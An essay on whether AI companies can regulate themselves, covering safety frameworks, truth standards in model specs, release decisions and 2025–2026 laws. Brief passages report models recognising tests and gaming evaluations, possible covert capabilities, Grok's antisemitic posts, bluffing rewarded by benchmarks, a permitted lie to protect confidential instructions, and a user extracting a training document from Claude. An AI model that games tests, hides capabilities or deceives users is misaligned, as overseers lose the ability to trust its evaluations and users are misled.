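# Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves? Internal Governance, Voluntary Commitments and How Model Standards Are Chosen

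## What self-regulation means and what it would have to replace

Self-regulation in artificial intelligence (AI) means that the companies that build AI models write their own rules, alone or together, and check their own compliance. These rules determine most of what a model may say, what it treats as true and how much danger its developer will tolerate. They matter most when someone has to decide whether a finished model is truthful and safe enough to release.

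A company developing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, needs a truth standard and a safety standard. A truth standard is a rule for what the model should assert, qualify or decline to assert, and on whose authority. It would apply when users ask whether a common medicine is safe in pregnancy and the studies conflict. A safety standard is a rule for which risks a model may pose and which safeguards it needs before the company continues training or releases it. It would apply if testers reported that the model can give detailed information about growing dangerous viruses.

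In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare. The companies may well have chosen correctly, but they stood to gain from the release and also decided how much doubt was acceptable.

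### The terms

Self-regulation is the broadest term. A typical example is the safety framework, a company's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. The company both writes the policy and judges whether a new model satisfies it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

Internal governance consists of the committees, officers, policies and boards through which a company decides how to build, test and release its models. For example, a company may give a safety officer the authority to hold back a launch. A company can have internal governance without making any public promise, and outsiders may never learn how it works.

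A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Six companies made one on 29 September 2026 when they signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (the 2026 Accord). Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

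Voluntary commitments can still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has repeatedly signalled that it can act against misleading claims about AI without an AI-specific statute. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI. But those cases concerned unsubstantiated claims about AI, so they are weak evidence that the FTC could enforce a promise about testing for biological weapons.

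External regulation consists of rules that a public authority makes and backs with penalties. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits social scoring, and companies cannot exempt themselves through their own policies.

Under supervised self-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority approves, oversees or enforces them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's proposal for such a scheme. Industry would fund a new, government-supervised Federal AI Regulation Organization, and developers would certify to it that they comply before releasing a "significantly more capable" model.

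### Four tasks

Whoever regulates must set a standard, check compliance with it, enforce it, and answer to the people it affects. BBB National Programs, an American body that runs self-regulation programmes, gives a similar list of what accountability takes: standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and a way to compare conduct with public expectations and stated commitments. Its list omits penalties, but regulation needs them because compliance with a rule that carries no penalty depends on the goodwill of those tempted to break it.

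Setting the standard means turning a concern into a specific limit, such as how much help with a virus is too much, and compared with what. A developer's staff usually know the model better than anyone else, which helps, but setting the limit also involves deciding whose harm counts, and technical knowledge does not settle that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules for frontier models, some of them law and others only bills or voluntary schemes. The current US state bills define catastrophe by high thresholds, around 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A model could therefore be acceptable under the American definition but not the European one, even if everyone agreed on what it can do.

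Checking compliance means finding out whether the model and the company meet the standard. This has become harder because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. A government inspector would face the same problem as a company's own testers, but would be independent of the company. Legislators have found it difficult to require independent audits, which are assessments by a body that the developer doesn't control and can't pressure into a favourable finding. CSIS reports that New York's bill first required developers to use outside evaluators, but lost that requirement after fierce opposition, before the governor signed it. In both New York and California, developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

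Enforcement means that a breach has consequences. Within a company, managers can discipline an engineer or postpone a launch, and a board can dismiss a chief executive, but only if the company chooses to act against itself. An outside authority does not need the company's consent, although its penalties may be small. New York's new law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and bad publicity would probably do more harm.

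The last task, answering to the people affected, is the easiest to forget. Those people must be able to learn the reasons for a decision, object to it, and have some means of overruling or replacing whoever made it. Customers can switch to another company and shareholders can vote, but a person harmed by a pathogen that a stranger made with a model's help may never have been a customer or a shareholder. Publishing a safety framework lets such a person learn what the company decided, which is useful, but gives them no power over the decision. Legislators at least face elections, although elections give voters little control over a decision as specific as a testing threshold.

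In a purely internal scheme, one company performs all four tasks. A law may move only some of them to the state, as New York's RAISE Act does. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to frameworks governing their development of frontier models, so they will still write much of the standard themselves. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

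By the definitions above, the RAISE Act is external regulation in form but fairly close to supervised self-regulation in content. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends this design on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, so the law should start by mandating transparency and holding developers to their safety commitments. This won't satisfy someone who thinks companies set bad standards, but it will be much more attractive to someone who worries that companies set decent standards and then drop them under pressure. Much of the dispute over self-regulation is about one or two of the four tasks, and the participants do not always notice which.

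### Filling a gap and replacing the law

The claim that self-regulation can substitute for law may mean that company rules can fill the gap until a law is passed or takes effect. It may also mean that company rules can perform the four tasks well enough that a legislature has no reason to act.

The EU has used voluntary promises only as a stopgap until its law applies. When it adopted the AI Act, many of the obligations were years away, so the Commission launched the AI Pact, which invites companies to comply with the key obligations before they become legally binding. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the pact as a way to ease the transition to the new rules.

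A company can consistently accept self-regulation as gap-filling but reject it as a replacement, and at least one large developer does. Anthropic signed the 2026 Accord but, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, also wants a new government agency with the power to test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters after the signing that the pact was "a start". That also sounds like gap-filling, although Meta's policy statement rejects government review before release. Trump's position is closer to replacement. Duball, who calls the pact a stopgap, reports that the president praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and continues to oppose federal legislation.

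The two claims need different evidence. Showing that voluntary rules usefully fill a gap only requires comparing them with having no rules, and a weak promise that companies keep half the time might pass that test. Showing that they make law unnecessary requires comparing them with the law a legislature could realistically pass and enforce. That is a higher bar, though lower than an ideal law would set, because real laws arrive late and contain mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is a decent argument for having company rules in the meantime, but not for relying on them indefinitely.

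Voluntary rules that stand in for legislation may also affect how soon legislation arrives. A company, or a government that dislikes regulation, can cite a signed pact as a reason to wait. But voluntary practice can also give legislators something to copy. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For example, California's governor vetoed the heavier S.B. 1047 in 2024 and signed the lighter S.B. 53 a year later. This record counts against the idea that voluntary rules simply keep legislation away. It also suggests that what companies were already willing to do has strongly influenced how much the law demands of them.

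### Where binding law stands in December 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated this October. An amendment in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

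The delay happened partly because the first of the four tasks had not been done. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write the technical standards that would fill in the details of the high-risk rules. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and it points companies to a code of practice to fill the gap in the meantime.

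California's S.B. 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Its duties, which include reporting safety incidents within 72 hours, begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by the same date. An Illinois law that also starts in 2027 requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS.

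According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary arrangement, under which companies may give the government access to models before release. The government does have other powers over AI companies, and that same month it used an export-control directive to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models. But the directive applied only to those models and set no general standard for later ones. An earlier order, from December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so judges could strike down the state rules.

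Congress has been at an impasse on AI, and the November elections may change that. In a letter of 19 November, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper told senior colleagues that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI and asked for clear rules to hold companies accountable and support for outside evaluation of models. Senate Democrats are now debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Any bill they pass would still need the signature of a president who opposes federal legislation, or enough votes to override a veto.

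## How companies decide what their models should treat as true

A model is truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match what it internally represents as true. If a chatbot tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, anyone can check an atlas and see that the statement is false. It is harder to establish whether the chatbot was also dishonest. Its training may have left it with Sydney stored as the capital, in which case the answer was honest but wrong. Or it may have had Canberra stored and answered Sydney because the user seemed to want that answer.

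A truth standard can aim at either, and companies do not use the words consistently. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls a model "truthful" if it sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026). By the definitions above, that is honesty. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, covers both, with one rule against lying and another requiring all factual claims about the world to be correct (OpenAI, 2025).

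### A standard against negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue for requiring truthfulness rather than honesty, mainly because outsiders can check it, although honesty looks fairer since nobody can avoid all mistakes. To check honesty, outsiders would have to find out what a model believes, and a developer who wanted a lying model could build one whose beliefs nobody can read. Honesty rules might also backfire, because if training rewards a particular falsehood and punishes dishonesty, a model can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". In a system with many parts, one part may also repeat a falsehood in good faith when another part had the information to correct it.

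Because perfect truthfulness is impossible, Evans and colleagues propose a rule against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would first decide how likely a statement is to be false, and whether that likelihood is acceptable given how confidently the system spoke. They would then decide whether the system should have recognised the problem, given the information it had, what current AI can understand about the topic, and the field's standards of evidence. They would not consider why the system made the statement. A chatbot would probably not break the rule by repeating an error from a normally reliable encyclopedia, but it would by inventing a court case that a quick search would have exposed as fake.

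Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that someone challenged afterwards. Industry, government or both could run these bodies. Evaluators would not have to settle disputed questions. An unqualified claim that high minimum wages do not reduce employment would count as negligent because it is overconfident, but the same view would pass if the system added that many people read the evidence differently. Even a statement that the Earth seems flat would pass if the system noted that almost every scientist disagrees. The drawback is that systems would add many caveats, though Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that don't overdo them.

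The proposal's definitions are stronger than its plans for institutions. Evaluators would need to understand each topic at least as well as the model they judge, which gets harder as models improve. Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. They suggest provisional rulings, little deference to precedent, and a focus on egregious untruths. Those measures would help against honest mistakes, but probably less against a government determined to control the answers. For now, AI companies mostly do both jobs themselves, apart from the occasional lawsuit.

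### Who writes the rules and who can change them

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Legal and communications staff give input alongside researchers, but the description doesn't specify whose view prevails when they disagree.

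OpenAI's rules on how its models handle truth have changed over time. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the 2024 version, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. By October 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to presume that users seek the truth and to correct factual errors gently, but still to drop the subject if a user insisted that the Earth is flat. A revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. These changes may all be improvements, but while OpenAI collects public feedback on the document, it needed nobody's consent to make them.

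Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it. Colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models also contributed. The constitution replaced a version from May 2023. Claude had struggled to apply the older instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026).

Anthropic published the new text on 21 January 2026, but a version of it was already in use. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values in late 2025. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. So for a while, customers were getting answers from a model whose truth standard they could not read. Publication ended that problem, but the episode shows that a company can change the standard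 its models follow before it publishes the change.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, has the boldest aim and the shortest rules. Musk wants its Grok models to be "maximally truth-seeking". The company pursues this partly through system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. It started publishing them in May 2025, after Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the prompt.

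That July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, and xAI added an instruction to reach conclusions independently of Musk and the company. Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders could follow these edits line by line, an advantage over a long statement of principles. The edits also showed how quickly a few people can change what a widely used model treats as true.

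### Authorities, disputes and lying on instruction

None of the three companies gives its models a ranked list of authorities. OpenAI cites scientific consensus on the shape of the Earth in its examples, and says its models should consult trusted external sources when they are unsure. Askell and colleagues want Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. In its July 2025 prompt for Grok 4, xAI asked for sources representing all sides and told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The prompt contained no comparable warning about governments or companies.

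Product decisions can also determine what a model treats as true, though less visibly. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations of its models for businesses on 24 November 2026, and some of these configurations can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Whoever chooses the journals and guidelines for such an index largely decides which sources the model treats as authoritative.

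OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to be balanced on political questions and to answer settled ones plainly. OpenAI warns its models against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask for multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and treat deliberately vague answers as "epistemic cowardice". These rules are sensible, but someone has to decide which questions are settled, and that is usually what people disagree about. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, credits the constitution with a meaningful contribution to transparency but notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules.

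The companies differ more on whether a customer can order a model to lie. OpenAI's rule against lying is a default that a business building a product on the model can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business wants to hide that its chatbot runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that the bot isn't sure and is just called Fred. OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies, so enforcement depends on its contract with the business.

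Anthropic lets a business give Claude another name and have it decline to say which model it is. But Claude should never directly deny being Claude, and a business cannot make it give users false information that could deceive them.

OpenAI's models may also lie to protect secrets. OpenAI ranks a good answer as the best outcome, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and, worst, revealing confidential information. If a user keeps probing for a confidential instruction and demands a yes or no, the model may falsely answer "no". OpenAI describes such cases as extremely unlikely in normal use. It has also promised never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Anthropic's honesty rule is still stricter, at least as written.

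### The price of a wrong answer

Companies have to decide when a model should guess, because never guessing makes it useless for many questions and always guessing will sometimes mislead people badly. OpenAI ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Few people would object to that order, but it doesn't settle when a model should answer, because it doesn't specify how much better or worse each result is than the others.

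Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. That is above zero only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%, and if it does 19 times as much, the threshold is 95%. On a test that gives no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank, the model should always guess, because a wrong answer carries no penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most of the field's tests work this way and so reward models for bluffing.

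Setting *c* requires a value judgment about how much worse it is to mislead someone than to leave them without an answer, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. That choice can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose one model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, while a more cautious one answers 600 and gets 570 right. The first model wins by 600 points to 540 if *c* = 1, but the cautious one wins by 480 to 200 if *c* = 3. A company that reports only one score has therefore chosen a value for *c*, knowingly or not.

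The point values also determine when a model should hedge. Suppose OpenAI's five outcomes are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −0.6 and −3 points. A model should then abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right, hedge from 50% to about 86%, and speak confidently above that. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.9, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, it should hedge from 10% and speak confidently from 50%. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking, but the second would produce a chatbot that answers far more readily and hedges much less when it is fairly sure.

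Declining to answer can also do harm. Someone with a fever at midnight who gets no answer may do something worse than follow slightly unreliable advice. If the model loses *a* points for abstaining, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*), so with *c* = 3 and *a* = 1 it should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. Evans and colleagues accept that the tolerated likelihood of error should vary with the context and that standards should become stricter as AI improves. OpenAI likewise asks for more explicit caution when an error could do serious harm. Neither gives numbers, and good ones would be hard to set for every subject, so when a company grades answers in training, someone has to judge how much error to tolerate.

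Companies have published some measurements. In March 2026, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 required that deployed models have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure contradict their own beliefs. Stating a limit makes it easier to criticise, and this one is too lenient, because a model that lies almost half the time under pressure is not truth-seeking.

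### A disputed question about pregnancy

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began changing the label of acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, to mention a possible link between its use in pregnancy and autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The agency acknowledged that nobody had established that the drug causes either condition. President Trump was much less careful and urged pregnant women to avoid it. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists responded that acetaminophen remained a safe choice for pain and fever in pregnancy, and the European Medicines Agency saw no reason to change its advice.

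Some studies had found an association, but the evidence was not evenly balanced. A 2024 Swedish study of about 2.5 million children by Ahlqvist and colleagues found no association when it compared siblings, which removes many differences between families. Untreated fever can also be dangerous in pregnancy, so a false alarm may do harm, just as false reassurance may.

Suppose a woman who is 20 weeks pregnant asks a chatbot whether she can take Tylenol for a fever. OpenAI's rules require the model to get the facts right, look things up if necessary, and express uncertainty that would or should affect what she does. A good answer would probably tell her that obstetricians recommend the drug for fever, that the FDA has raised a possible association but has not shown that the drug causes harm, and that she should treat the fever and contact her doctor. If she instead asked what to take "since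 Tylenol causes autism", the model would also have to address the unsupported premise.

OpenAI's published rules don't settle whether the FDA's position counts as a valid opposing view, which calls for balance, or whether giving it equal weight would be false neutrality.

Anthropic's rules do so a little more clearly. Claude should follow the evidence even when an official body disagrees, so it could tell her that the evidence for harm is weak and that the sibling study is evidence against harm. This is probably the better answer for her, and it protects users when an agency has made a mistake or come under political pressure. But it makes the model's reading of the research the final authority, and that reading depends on how Anthropic trained it. If Claude misjudges the studies, the same error may reach a great many patients.

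xAI's July 2025 prompt would send Grok looking for sources on all sides, with extra suspicion of the media's opinions. It offers no way to weigh a regulator against a medical society once the model has found both, so the answer would depend heavily on the search results and on habits from training.

Under the standard that Evans and colleagues propose, a chatbot that flatly asserted that acetaminophen causes autism would be stating a negligent falsehood. One that called the drug completely safe for every pregnancy might be too. The answers in between would pass, including several that would leave a woman who asked with quite different impressions. That limit is reasonable for an outside judge, who should not punish models over emphasis, but it would leave much of what matters to her up to the company.

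The case is harder if a seller of herbal remedies instructs its chatbot to tell pregnant customers that acetaminophen causes autism. Anthropic explicitly bars businesses from using Claude to deceive users in harmful ways or to endanger their health. The seller's explicit instruction would override OpenAI's rule against lying, but OpenAI's separate rules on physical harm might still stop the model. OpenAI's usage policies would also give it grounds to act against the seller.

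### The government as a customer

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

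The order requires agencies to include the principles in new contracts for language models. A vendor that breaks them and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees purchasing policy, issued guidance on carrying out the order. Vendors must supply documentation, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and must give government users a way to report outputs that break the principles. The order lets companies show compliance by disclosing material such as system prompts and evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

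Much of this is close to what the companies already promise. The order's complaints include an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which was a factual error. They also include a chatbot that objected to misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's October 2025 rules contain almost the same hypothetical, and under them a model may answer with just "yes" when asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. Versions of the question had circulated online since at least 2024, so the overlap doesn't show that the order influenced OpenAI.

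The objection to the order is that it lets the state define truth. The order lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of an ideology that it says distorts AI outputs. Researchers study both and disagree about their size and causes. A government that treats a model's mention of them as a sign of bias takes a side in a dispute while demanding neutrality. Some vendors will avoid the subject rather than risk losing a contract. The order names only one political side's dogmas, and a later president could replace them with others. This is the danger of capture that Evans and colleagues described, and it affects the companies even without a new law on what models may say.

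Defenders of the order can fairly reply that every buyer specifies what it wants, and that a government has good reason not to buy tools that slant their answers. The order covers only models that agencies purchase, and it expresses reluctance to regulate private products. This limits its reach substantially if companies make a separate version for the government, but less so if they find it cheaper to train a single model for everybody, because the public would then get the government's version of neutrality too.

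The acetaminophen case would be a good test of the order. A health agency whose leaders had warned against the drug might buy a chatbot that told its staff the evidence of harm was weak. The order's wording should protect that answer, since it requires scientific inquiry and honesty about uncertainty. But the agency, as the customer, would decide whether the vendor had broken the contract.

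## How companies set safety standards and decide on a release

Companies describe their safety standards in more detail than their truth standards, partly because they have to use safety standards to make decisions about particular models. Most large developers set out the procedure in a safety framework, and the steps are similar across companies. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests whether a model has reached that threshold, adds the safeguards required at that threshold, and decides whether those safeguards are enough.

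### From a danger to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could do the work.

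Testers then look for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, for instance by comparing how far novices get on a task with and without its help. Anthropic's safeguards for the lower threshold include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on which customers are exempt, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and security measures against theft of the model's weights.

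The less risk a company will tolerate, the stronger its safeguards must be. Suppose it expects 20 serious attempts a year to build a weapon with its model, each with a 1% chance of success without safeguards. That makes 0.2 successful attacks a year. If the company tolerates one attack in a thousand years, its safeguards must stop 99.5% of attempts. With the same test results, stopping 95% is enough if it tolerates one in a hundred years.

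Companies rarely publish a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks, and all 12 got less than 25% for defining acceptable risk. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them, so outsiders usually can't tell what level of risk a company has in mind when it calls its safeguards adequate.

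### One model's route to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its most contested threshold was for automating AI research, which worries Anthropic because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner.

Anthropic treats this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective training compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

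Under the policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development and release. In October 2024 the officer's role went to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped lead the research that the role is meant to restrain.

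Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve a Risk Report only if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Otherwise, the policy gives nobody the power to overrule the two executives, although the board could replace the chief executive.

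Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the earlier Mythos 5 and set out its argument as a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also included Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors but is hardly independent.

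Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, describing the model and its test results. In it, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

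The difference could still affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report. It must get one if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If the company has crossed the threshold but no particular model has, Anthropic could argue that it doesn't have to get a review. The Trust could ask for one anyway, using a power it gained in April 2026.

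On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since April, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks fit. This is reassuring about Anthropic's intentions, but the company can also choose when to resume releases.

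### Who can stop a release

The four companies below give the release decision to different people. The details for Anthropic come from its July 2026 policy, and the details for the other three come from their 2025 frameworks and public commitments.

| Company | Who decides | Who appoints them | Who else can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive; the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer | The board and the Trust, if the case rests largely on rivals' risks |
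| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | The board appoints the chief executive, who appoints the advisory group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Unspecified in the framework | Nobody whom the framework names |
| Meta | "A leadership team" | Unspecified in the framework | Nobody whom the framework names |

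OpenAI has the clearest veto. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it, whereas its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the chief executive can reject. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which chooses its members. OpenAI confirmed the committee's powers in October 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so the company would probably find them harder to abolish than a clause in its own policy. That autumn, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever held up a model.

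Anthropic's Trust has less say over individual releases but more over who runs the company. Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that the trustees would choose their own successors and, in time, elect a majority of the board. The Trust could therefore replace the directors if it lost confidence in how they supervised Amodei, but this would be a slow way to stop an imminent release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

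Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led the company's AGI Safety Council in 2025, and two other senior managers chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council. These executives can refuse to approve a model, and they may know it well, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. At Meta, the leadership team can demand more tests or safeguards before it approves a release. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model that stays above its "high" risk threshold and calls for stopping development at the "critical" one, but the same leadership team judges whether a model has reached either level.

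### When a rival is less careful

Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. OpenAI added such a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

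Anthropic's current policy takes competitors into account in two ways. If Anthropic is about to have a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the industry as a whole poses a high risk, Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did.

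The definition of a risk can contain a similar allowance. Stelling and colleagues report that one of the criteria OpenAI and Meta use to decide which risks to include is that the risk must be "net new". If a rival's model already makes some kind of attack possible, a second model with the same ability arguably adds no new risk.

The argument for these clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may lose the market to careless ones. It would lose money, influence and the advanced models its safety researchers need. This is a serious argument, because if a dangerous model is already available to everyone, strict safeguards on a second one may prevent very few attacks.

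But every company can make the argument at once. Suppose five companies' models each add an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe a year. The total risk is about 4.9%, and withdrawing one model would reduce it only to about 3.9%. Each company can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without its model, so all five carry on. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. A company also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, and it has an incentive to find them poor.

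Anthropic sensibly requires its board and the Trust to approve any case that relies heavily on this argument. The company must also publish how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment serves a similar purpose, since it would at least let critics challenge the change.

### Learning tools and commitments

Stelling and colleagues carried out their evaluation at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and published it in December 2025. They drew 65 weighted criteria from a risk management scheme based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% on one it covers moderately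 but with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

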